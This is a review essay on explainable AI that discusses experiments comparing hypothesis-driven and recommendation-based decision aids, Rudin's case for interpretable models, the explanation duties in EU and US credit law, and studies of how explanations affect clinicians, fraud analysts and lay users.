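Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, tested evidence that builds up over time. Their 275 participants saw six maps, each showing the track of a ship that might be fishing illegally. For each map, they judged which of three ports the ship was heading for and whether to send the Coast Guard.

The algorithm behind the aid compares a ship's track with the best route to each possible goal. The further the track departs from that route, the less likely the goal. For example, a car that drives past the turning for a petrol station is less likely to be heading there. For each goal, the hypothesis-driven aid picked out the movement that gave the most evidence for that goal and the movement after which support for it dropped most. A second group saw the algorithm's single best guess with an explanation,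 and a third saw an explanation with the probability of every goal. The algorithm was wrong half the time.

The researchers compared the hypothesis-driven aid with two rival aids on two judgements for each of six maps, which gives 24 comparisons of Brier scores. The hypothesis-driven aid did significantly better in 7, significantly worse in 5, and showed no clear difference in the other 12. On the choice of port, people did better with the single best guess on the first three maps and with the hypothesis-driven aid on the last three. The researchers had designed the first two maps to be simple and the other four to be complex, and they conclude that their method helps in complex situations.

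Complexity may explain this pattern, but the third map was complex and showed the opposite result. The pattern could also have appeared because most of the algorithm's failures fell on the last three maps, which would have given people a wrong guess to copy there and a right one on the others.

The reliance figures for the port question are consistent with that reading. The hypothesis-driven aid led to less over-reliance and more under-reliance than both alternatives, as it did with house prices when compared with a recommendation. Alshehri and colleagues define both measures by wrong answers, so a person counts as over-relying if they are wrong when the algorithm is wrong, even if the two chose different ports.

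The paper's results on reliance for the Coast Guard question are harder to use because it describes a p value of 0.02 as not significant and one of 0.11 as marginally significant. At least one of these descriptions or numbers must be wrong.

People who saw the probabilities took about 15% longer than people who used the hypothesis-driven aid, which showed only evidence. But people found the explanation of a single guess more satisfying and more complete than the evidence for and against.

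### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

| | House prices | Incomes | Word puzzles | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 ports, then yes or no |
| Model right | 50% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| Unaided group | no | yes | yes | no |

The model's accuracy may best explain why the studies' results differ. The break-even calculation from the house-price data predicts almost no difference between the designs when the model is right 70% to 75% of the time. At 70%, misplaced reliance would be 35% with a recommendation and 33% with the hypothesis-driven aid. At 75%, both would be 32%. No experiment with a few hundred people could detect differences that small, and the income and word-puzzle experiments found no significant difference in participants' accuracy. The two experiments with a clear reduction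 in over-reliance both used a model that was wrong half the time. The four studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test in which only the model's accuracy varies.

The number of options also matters. In the house-price experiment, the recommendation group wasn't told how well the evidence fitted the other two bands, so the hypothesis-driven group had more information. The income experiment had only two options, and the group given a recommendation and evidence had the same evidence as the evaluative AI group. That comparison therefore mostly tested whether it helps to hide the recommendation and put the evidence behind buttons. This fits the earlier argument that evaluative AI suits diagnosis better than yes-or-no decisions.

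Having to click buttons to see the evidence may also explain why evaluative AI brought no benefit. Kornowicz points out that participants in the house-price study saw some evidence by default, while his had to ask for all of it. In his experiment, people who got the evidence automatically scored 0.185, and people who had to click scored 0.230. But unopened evidence can't explain why people with evaluative AI did worse on average than people with no AI, because a person who never clicks has the same information as a person with no AI and should do about as well. Their worse average was either chance or an effect of the evidence on people who read it.

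This leaves designers with an awkward choice. Showing all the evidence at once takes away some of the user's control over what to examine, which is central to Miller's proposal, but if users have to ask for the evidence, some will not look at it.

Differences in stakes cannot explain this conflict. Higher stakes should make people more willing to examine evidence, but the benefit was smaller in the income experiment, which paid more per decision. It paid up to £1.50 for each estimate, while the house-price experiment paid a single £2 bonus to anyone who got at least nine of the 12 houses right. The stakes in both experiments were far lower than those Miller has in mind.

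There was also less to gain in the income task. People with no AI scored 0.200 and the AI itself 0.178, and 44% of the unaided participants did better than the AI, so any aid based on that model was unlikely to improve their estimates much. The house-price experiment found that hypothesis-driven support beat two other kinds of AI support. It had no unaided group, so we can't tell how much there was to gain or whether hypothesis-driven support was better than no support.

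The house-price and income experiments also left out the shortlist in Miller's prototype, which would have been of little use with only two or three options. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people labelled images more accurately when they saw a set of likely labels. This result supports shortlists, but not the columns of evidence meant to accompany them.

### Experts

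Professionals could do better or worse with evaluative AI than these participants did. They know more about the subject, so they are more likely to notice when the evidence is deceptive. But they may use the model less. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's advice were less likely to use it, although the AI was more accurate. If hiding the recommendation raises under-reliance more among professionals than it did among lay people, the break-even point will be lower for professionals.

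Le and colleagues have also designed a test on skin-cancer diagnosis, a task much closer to the one in Miller's paper. It uses two versions of EvaSkan, the web application from *Visual Evaluative AI*. *Understanding the Web Interface of Recommendation-Driven Decision-Aid* describes the first, which shows participants one recommended diagnosis with the evidence for and against it. *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid* describes the second, which lets participants choose which of the seven diagnoses to examine. In both, participants rate the likelihood of every diagnosis.

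The study's online supplement, *Domain 2*, sets out the procedure but gives no results. Participants first describe their role and rate their experience of diagnosing skin cancer, from none to expert. They then use both versions, on eight images each, say which they prefer, and discuss the evidence in an interview. Because each person uses both versions, differences in ability between people don't affect the comparison, which helps when participants are hard to recruit. The task also has seven possible diagnoses, so evidence about alternatives can matter more than it would with two or three.

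The aid describes each image using seven visual features, including reddish structures, whitish veils and irregular dots. The seventh is lines made by hair, an irrelevant feature that Le and colleagues used as an example earlier. A dermatologist would probably dismiss a diagnosis based on hair, but a beginner may see only a long bar in one of the columns and not realize that the feature is irrelevant.

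## What do high-stakes uses require of an explanation?

In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, someone who misjudged every house lost only the chance of a £2 bonus. A wrong decision in a clinic, court or bank can take away someone's life, freedom or home, and the person harmed is rarely the one who made the decision. Researchers disagree about what an AI system should have to provide in such cases. Some would allow only models that people can interpret. Others would accept proof that the model works, and regard explanations of single cases as distracting or even harmful. Many want explanations so that somebody can overrule or challenge the model, while Miller would replace the model's recommendation with evidence.

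### Only models that people can read

Rudin (2018) takes the strictest view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a judge cannot tell whether the case at hand is in the other 10%.

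An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Many US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of relying on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not.

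She would replace COMPAS with something like this list of rules, which an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Florida:

- Predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20.
- Predict one for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences.
- Predict one for anybody with more than three earlier offences.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

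share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that the resulting rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false predictions, although COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

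That calculation is an argument against long questionnaires, whether or not anyone can read the model. According to Rudin, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Keeping it secret does a different kind of harm, because a judge who doesn't know that the score ignores how serious the current crime is may assume that it's already included.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still improve users' functional understanding of a system, make clinicians more accurate when they work with it, and help them justify their decisions. The accuracy claim is the easiest to test, and the *Nature Medicine* study gave it little support, since explanations did not make lay people noticeably better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

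Rudin herself accepts post-hoc explanations for one use, finding faults in a model. She describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the equipment, not anything about the patient's body. She thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. A developer looking for faults needs only one revealing clue and can then check it, but a doctor relying on an explanation for one patient needs that explanation to be right.

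### Does accuracy suffer?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for tables with meaningful columns. When she helped to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. An interpretable model also matched the best black box on the FICO loan records, which supports her view. But skilled teams worked hard to build readable models for these problems, and Rudin admits that many organisations have nobody who could do so.

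The evidence for images is weaker. Visual Evaluative AI lost little accuracy by classifying skin images from named concepts, but it still detects those concepts with a neural network that nobody can interpret, so the method is only partly interpretable. Whether this result supports Rudin's claim depends on how interpretability is defined. She leaves the definition to each field, which is sensible in practice but makes her claim hard to refute.

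Free text is the hardest case for her argument. In 2018 she had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites experiments by Brodeur and colleagues in which a large language model outperformed physicians on several tasks, including second opinions on emergency cases. A short list of rules could hardly do the same. But the paper also cites randomised studies in which a capable model did not necessarily improve physicians' decisions. A hospital might therefore lose less in practice by choosing a simpler model than a benchmark suggests.

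Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This fits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model seems to vary from task to task, and buyers could see the loss before deciding. Either rule would threaten companies that earn money from each prediction. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

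### Proof that it works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs helped. Surgeons had a plausible theory for removing as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients, but trials later showed it was false. Medicine could judge AI as it judges drugs, by testing whether it works, even if nobody can explain how.

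*To explain or not to explain?* collects further arguments for this view. Health professionals may care more about whether a source is trustworthy than about how it produced its information. Explanations may also make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* criticises post-hoc methods as unstable, not very faithful to the model, and insufficiently tested in clinics.

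The main difficulty is deciding what to test. One neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The records supported this, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. Further testing on similar records would only have confirmed the prediction. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have endangered people with asthma. With a readable model, a doctor could have seen the favourable score for asthma and objected. A trial in which the predictions guided treatment would also have revealed the problem, but only by putting patients at risk.

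The network that read the word "portable" raises a similar worry, since it could do well in one hospital and fail in another with different equipment. Proof that a model works therefore has to come from the place where people will use it and the decision they will use it for, and it no longer holds when either changes. Until a system meets this demanding standard, explanations that help people find faults are still useful. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) reviews the criticisms of explainable AI and finds no decisive argument for abandoning research into better methods. That conclusion is compatible with most criticisms of current methods.

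Babic and colleagues, in a paper quoted by HealthExec, consider the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare overstated. But where fair procedure matters, they recommend using an interpretable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate. A patient mostly wants the doctor to find the tumour, whereas a defendant also has a claim to know the rule the court is applying, however accurate the model is.

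### Judgement and the right to object

Professionals may also need explanations to use their own judgement. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that doctors have discretion only because it serves the patient's health and wishes. If patients demonstrably do better when doctors use an AI, a doctor has no right to ignore it. But she may, and sometimes must, depart from its advice if she has arguments that the advice is wrong for this patient. To form such arguments, she presumably needs to know what the AI took into account. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* likewise calls for explanations that let physicians reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output.

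On this reasoning, the doctor's claim to an explanation depends on results. If doctors who overrule a system mostly make their patients worse off, they should have less discretion to do so. A refused loan applicant has a claim even if the model is more accurate than any loan officer over thousands of cases, because it may still have used a wrong entry for one of her payments. She can find that out only if somebody tells her what the decision was based on.

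Greengrass objects that someone who can read an explanation cannot necessarily correct the system. An explanation written by a model is one more output that somebody has to check. Drawing on work by Zhang and colleagues, he asks whether clinicians can detect a wrong output, whether they can correct it without excessive effort, and whether missing it could do serious damage. Explanations help only with detection. Requiring a pathologist to confirm a melanoma before major surgery would limit the damage from a wrong suggestion, whatever explanation came with it.

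He also thinks a clinically useful explanation should help to distinguish alternatives, show what supports or weakens each, and reveal missing information. This is close to Miller's proposal. An example from Rudin shows why comparing alternatives matters. She reproduces two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first would probably find it convincing, but comparing the two shows that neither explains its label.

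The case for also withholding the recommendation is weaker. In the house-price and ship experiments, withholding it made people reject more of the model's right answers. When a thoroughly tested system is nearly always right and a missed diagnosis can be fatal, hiding its answer could do more harm than good. A hospital could still show the evidence for the alternatives next to the answer.

### What the law requires

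An explanation can inform the person affected by a decision, help someone oversee the system, or show a regulator how the system works. The EU's AI Act treats these as separate duties, and US credit law covers mainly the first.

| Whom it serves | Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | AI Act, Article 86 | On request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |
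| The person affected | Regulation B (US credit) | The principal reasons for a refusal |
| The overseer | AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| The organisation using the system | AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that cover accuracy, limitations, risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain outputs |
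| The regulator | AI Act, Article 11 | Technical documentation that shows compliance |

None of these provisions requires an inherently interpretable model. The words "where applicable" in Article 13 suggest that a system could comply without explaining individual outputs, as long as its users can interpret them and use them properly. Article 14 requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An explanation that makes a wrong answer more persuasive would work against that aim.

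Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The annex does not generally include AI in medical devices, which counts as high-risk under a separate provision. A borrower who is refused credit can therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86 that a patient with a misdiagnosed mole lacks. Even an explanation might not give patients what they need. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

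The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers Articles 11, 13 and 14. It is less clear whether it covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system.

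Rudin complained in 2018 that EU data-protection law left open whether a legally required explanation has to be faithful. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who could not get a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It also suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, could be enough.

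Regulation B is clearer because it requires the reasons a lender gives to be accurate. A lender that took its reasons from a simple imitation of its model, like the one ProPublica built of COMPAS, might break the rule by naming a factor the model never used.

A lender that must give accurate reasons still has to choose a method for finding them. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for her credit in use and 10 for her payment record. People who only just passed average 35 and 22, so her largest shortfall is in credit use (15 points against 12). All applicants together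 average 30 and 28, so by that comparison her largest shortfall is in her payment record (18 against 10). With only two factors, the applicant will probably read both reasons anyway, but with 23, the choice of method may decide which ones she sees, since the commentary advises against giving more than four.

The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it does not tell her whether she moved too recently.

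### Clinicians who check moles

The law treats oversight as the ability to understand and overrule a system. Clinicians who already use such systems described a wider range of roles in interviews. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, 2025) reports these interviews with 30 people who detect melanoma: 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers, who are technicians specialising in skin imaging. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had experience with AI tools.

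Some participants treated the AI as one source of information among many. Others consulted it after deciding, to check themselves, or asked it for a second opinion when they were still unsure. It could also guide clinicians before they had formed a view, but many participants distrusted that use. They thought beginners had the most to gain from such guidance, but would also be the least likely to notice its mistakes and might never develop their own judgement.

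Experienced clinicians mostly wanted confirmation. One melanographer described deciding first and then switching on the AI for "a nice confirmation". A dermatologist said the tool changed only their confidence. Such reassurance is justified only if the AI agrees with right decisions more often than with wrong ones. If it tends to miss the same unusual melanomas as the clinician, its agreement will make her more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

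Another dermatologist would remove a doubtful lesion even if the AI classified it as benign. A second opinion used this way cannot spare any patient an operation, the benefit other participants hoped for.

The information one dermatologist needed before using an AI included the training data, how the developers took and processed the images, the sensitivity and specificity, the limitations, and validation with the dermatologist's own patients. This information concerns the system in general and is close to what Article 13 requires. It supports the case for validated performance more than the case for explaining each output. However, the interviews record opinions, and many participants came from the researchers' professional networks. Partridge did not test whether any of these roles led to better diagnoses.

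### Routine choices and unusual patients

Confirmation was also popular in intensive care, but only for some decisions. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They observed six care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four real cases. Each doctor saw a different AI display for each of three cases and had no AI for the fourth. The displays drew on 100 similar patients from hospital records. Depending on the version, they showed typical or unusual features of the case, predicted risks, the treatments other clinicians had chosen, or a recommendation.

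When guidelines largely determined the treatment, the doctors wanted the AI to confirm that they were following the guidelines rather than offer new ideas. They saw more use for new information when a patient was unusual or when doctors' practice varied, as it does over how much fluid to give. In complex cases they preferred what one called "true data", such as the outcomes of comparable patients under each treatment.

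An interpretable system could handle the routine part, since a written guideline is already a set of rules. The unusual part is harder because unusual patients have few close matches. The interactive displays gave no recommendation for a treatment that fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received, and one doctor complained that the display "never really provided an answer". Comparing outcomes can also mislead, because doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. Patients who went without those drugs may therefore look better off, just as asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records. Several doctors rejected the AI when it favoured withholding both fluids and blood-pressure drugs.

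Some information may have influenced the doctors even though it wasn't a recommendation. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. The groups are small, and a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. If the effect is real, even a neutral list of options could push people towards the options on it, which matters for evaluative AI.

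For another patient, the AI flagged a history of heart-valve disease as unusual. The flag led four of the five doctors who saw it to investigate. They concluded that the problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the flag suggested. The list of typical features had no visible influence on anyone. An explanation that picks out surprising features might therefore be more useful to these doctors than one that ranks features by importance.

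Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the AI improved the doctors' decisions, and for some of those decisions nobody knows the best treatment. Many of the doctors also considered the cases straightforward, although the researchers had picked them for their complexity. An aid that shows evidence only for complex cases therefore needs a way to identify them, and its users may disagree with the result.

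### When there is no time to explain

High-stakes decisions call for careful examination of the evidence, but they often have to be made quickly. When doctors first suspect sepsis, they start treatment without time to compare columns of evidence, because delay may be more dangerous than treating too much. Days later, when deciding which treatment to withdraw first, the same doctors may have time to look at alternatives. Greengrass similarly contrasts a procedure that is hard to reverse, where a clinician may have to act before she can question the AI's reasons, with a risk estimate in an outpatient clinic. For urgent decisions, most of the checking has to happen in advance, through testing, training and limits on what the system can trigger by itself.

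Having many cases to review can rule out a method even when no single case is urgent. The intensive-care teams reviewed five to ten patients in about two hours, or 12 to 24 minutes for each. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people who explored the evidence took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who saw only a recommendation. A dermatologist in Partridge's study mentioned a patient with 100 lesions, and an extra 20 seconds for each lesion would add about 33 minutes to the appointment.

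A clinic could let the AI screen all the lesions and show evidence only for the doubtful ones. This would save most of the review time, but nobody would see the evidence for a melanoma that the AI passed as harmless. The evidence can help only with the lesions that remain after screening, so the screening itself needs validated performance, above all a low rate of missed melanomas. A dermatologist had the opposite problem with a tool that circled every small change in a patient's skin, and switched it off to compare the photographs by hand.

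Loan officers do not have time to weigh the evidence on thousands of routine applications, but each refused applicant has only one refusal to read. US lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of their decision, so software can work out the reasons for every refusal without slowing officers down.

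## How can a team choose and test an explanation method?

A bank can explain every refusal on time and still send people the wrong kind of explanation. Researchers have published several procedures for choosing an explanation method. They differ mainly in how much of the choice they leave to the team.

### Cards, questions and mental models

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, propose two cards. Researchers would fill in the first once for each explanation method, recording which models and data it works with, how closely it follows the model and how much its output varies by chance. A team would fill in the second for each user, with the help of a questionnaire. It includes questions that are easy to forget, such as whether an inherently transparent model is an option, whether the explanation can show other people's records, whether it should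 stay the same if the model changes, and whether this person always needs an explanation.

The cards are separate because needs and properties do not match one to one. For example, "privacy" could mean hiding other customers' records, certain features or the model's logic, and each meaning rules out different methods. An expert therefore has to match needs to properties case by case and record the reasons, including any needs the chosen method does not meet. Two experts could recommend different methods from the same cards.

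*Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) presents a framework for small, low-power devices that uses fixed rules for part of this work. The rules turn each of three preset profiles of what users want into limits that a method must meet. This makes the process easier to repeat, but the judgement is now built into the rules, which may not suit a particular clinic.

Dhar and colleagues ask who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They suggest methods and formats for developers, operators (such as bankers), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (such as customers) in tables, but only as "indicative starting points". At each step they also consider whom the choice leaves out.

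Their worked example is an imaginary model that predicts whether a heart-failure patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For the clinician, they choose SHAP scores in a ranked bar chart with a one-sentence summary, but their table recommends SHAP for developers and validators, not for operators like this clinician. They argue that good presentation can make SHAP accessible, but the chart lists high blood pressure as the third factor while the summary lists earlier readmissions instead. A clinician who read both would not know which to believe. The explanation was also meant to support action, but SHAP scores cannot show what treating the patient's low sodium would do.

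*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND-X, a six-step process that bases explanations on how users think about the task. A team takes a classifier, finds out how people make the same judgement, produces explanations in those terms, sets goals for the explanations, adapts them to the audience and tests them. To apply MIND-X to fake product reviews, the researchers interviewed ten people, who thought aloud as they judged reviews. They then wrote the cues these people used, such as generic praise, into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified the reviews and explained its answers.

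Next, 166 people online compared these texts for six reviews with highlighted words from a different classifier. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better), ratings averaged 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so the questionnaire probably measured general preference more than separate qualities.

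People clearly preferred the texts, but the study did not measure whether the texts helped them spot fakes. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the texts could only persuade people of correct answers. The instructions were also not designed to reproduce the classifier's reasoning. One text called a review of a bath toy fake partly because it saw a contradiction in the reviewer buying the toy for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday, although a parent could easily have bought two.

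None of these three papers shows that its procedure works better than leaving the choice to an experienced team. Vermeire and colleagues had planned their validation but not carried it out, Dhar and colleagues offer a thought experiment, and Naveed and colleagues collected ratings of one product of their process. The procedures are still useful as checklists, because they can alert a team early to constraints that are expensive to discover late, such as a rule against showing customer records in an explanation.

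### One credit model, three users

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from a vendor, so it can query the model but not see inside it. The bank should first ask whether a transparent model would do as well, since one matched a black box on the FICO records, and should test one before renewing the contract. Until then, three people need explanations of the vendor's model. One is the model validator, who checks the bank's models before and during use.

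| | Applicant | Loan officer | Model validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the bank refuse me, and what would have got me the loan? | Is there a reason to overrule the score here? | Does the model behave acceptably for every kind of applicant? |
| Constraints | Accurate reasons, no technical knowledge, no access to other customers' records | A few minutes per file, little knowledge of machine learning | No access to the model's internals, but several weeks to work |
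| Ruled out | Similar past cases, SHAP scores as advice | Counterfactuals, a list of all 23 scores | Circuit tracing, explanations of single cases |
| Chosen | Her recorded data, the main reasons and a tested counterfactual | The score and the strongest factors on each side, with links to the file | Large numbers of direct queries, error rates by group |
| Measure of success | Applicants find mistakes in a test record, and those who follow the advice get the loan | Lower losses than with the score alone | The validator finds faults hidden in test models, with few false alarms |

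To find the main reasons for a refusal, the bank can replace the applicant's entries with typical values for people who only just passed, and see how much the score changes. It should try pairs of entries as well as single ones, in case either of two problems is enough on its own.

The counterfactual needs more care. Suppose the applicant would have got the loan with 40% of her credit limit in use instead of 78%. Paying down her cards would also reduce the number of cards near their limit, so the bank has to change both entries before it runs the model again. The advice may also become wrong when the vendor retrains the model. The bank could put an expiry date on the letter and honour the advice until then. If applicants follow the advice and are still refused, rerunning the old model on their new data will show whether the advice was wrong or the model has changed.

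The loan officer cannot change the applicant's finances, so a counterfactual is of little use to them. Unlike the model, they can learn facts missing from its data, such as the hospital stay behind the missed payments. The display should therefore direct them to the file, for example by linking "missed payments in March and April" to the applicant's letters from those months. This is the least certain of the three choices, because it works only if officers use what they find to make better decisions. Evaluative AI would also hide the score, but little evidence supports doing so when there are only two options. The bank could test hiding the score in a separate version.

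The validator could change one feature at a time in 10,000 real files and count how often the decision flips. With 23 features, that takes 230,000 queries, and changing every pair of features takes 2.53 million, so the bank should negotiate the price of test queries before it signs the contract. To measure how well the validator's methods work, the bank can train models on its own records and hide a fault in some of them, such as reliance on a field that staff fill in only after a borrower has defaulted. Some of the models must be sound, because otherwise a validator who rejected every model would get a perfect score.

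### When no explanation is the right choice

The same bank employs analysts who review suspicious card payments, and its fraud model gives each payment a risk score. Two studies of this kind of work suggest that the bank should start without a list of SHAP scores, even though adding one would be easy.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional analysts to review real online purchases. The analysts saw the purchase details alone, the details with the model's score, or the details with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for tree-based models). They were slowest but most accurate with the details alone. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding an explanation restored only part of the lost accuracy.

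The researchers had selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent. This matters more than it might seem. Imagine an explanation that helps analysts catch 10 more of every 100 frauds but makes them block 5 more of every 100 honest purchases. When half of the purchases are fraudulent, accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points. When 15% are, it changes by

0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 5 = −2.75 points.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, new purchases and the actual fraud rate of 15%. Each condition had 500 purchases. The analysts could also pass a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Instead of accuracy, the main measure was the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of the revenue from perfect decisions:

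regret = [(β + δλ) × value of honest purchases blocked + α × value of frauds allowed] / [(1 + λ) × value of all honest purchases].

Here β is the chance that a blocked customer abandons the purchase, λ is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of this purchase, δ is the chance of losing that business, and α is the cost of a missed fraud per dollar of the purchase. If β + δλ = 0.6 and α = 1.5, an analyst who blocks two honest $50 purchases costs the shop $60, and one who allows a single $1,000 fraud costs it $1,500, even though the second analyst made fewer mistakes.

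With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods added value. This doesn't prove that explanations are useless, and three analysts cannot represent the whole profession. But explanations take time to build and read, so the bank should add one only after a test shows it reduces losses. Separately, customers may still want a reason when the bank blocks their payment.

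### Why ratings and technical scores cannot replace a test

Tests with professionals are expensive, so teams often instead calculate how faithful an explanation is to the model or ask people to rate it, but either approach can give the wrong answer.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people recruited online solved chess puzzles. For up to ten practice puzzles, an assistant corrected their mistakes by recommending the best move. One group got no explanation. A second got "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no useful information, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got explanations they could learn from, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help.

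The score for a puzzle was

1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds),

so solving a puzzle in the minimum two moves and 30 seconds scores 0.129, and taking 48 seconds scores 0.102.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, people given useful explanations did significantly better than those given placebic ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than those given none. Among the 96 people who filled in the questionnaire, the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the assistant explained its moves. A team relying on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the useful explanations. Measuring performance during practice would not have helped either, because the placebic group had the highest average there.

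The study's designers expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but found no such effect. They also predicted that the two kinds of explanation would be equally satisfying, and they treat finding no difference as support for this, but a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. The test scores exclude the 44% of attempts that people abandoned, took too long over or filled with mistakes. The share excluded was almost the same in each group, so the exclusions probably did not create the result.

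Technical scores have a different weakness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more faithful explanations help people predict a model in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Their 200 participants saw jagged curves, each containing a peak or a valley that determined how a simulated AI would classify it. Other bumps looked similar, so people needed a heat map to find the right section. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. The researchers moved the highlighted section so that it overlapped the right one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

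| Overlap | People | Correct predictions | Described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would get 50%. People did clearly worse at 55% and 70% than at 100%, so faithfulness matters. But going from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from 15 points worse to 2 points better for the less accurate heat map. A higher faithfulness score might therefore make a large difference to users or none.

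Even with perfect heat maps, 28 of the 51 people correctly predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 answers. Of the 23 who did better, only 12 could describe the rule. Ratings were again a poor guide to how well people could predict the AI's answers. At 70% overlap, 40% of people said they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted little better than chance. Across the four groups, no rating had an average correlation above 0.24 with the accuracy of people's predictions.

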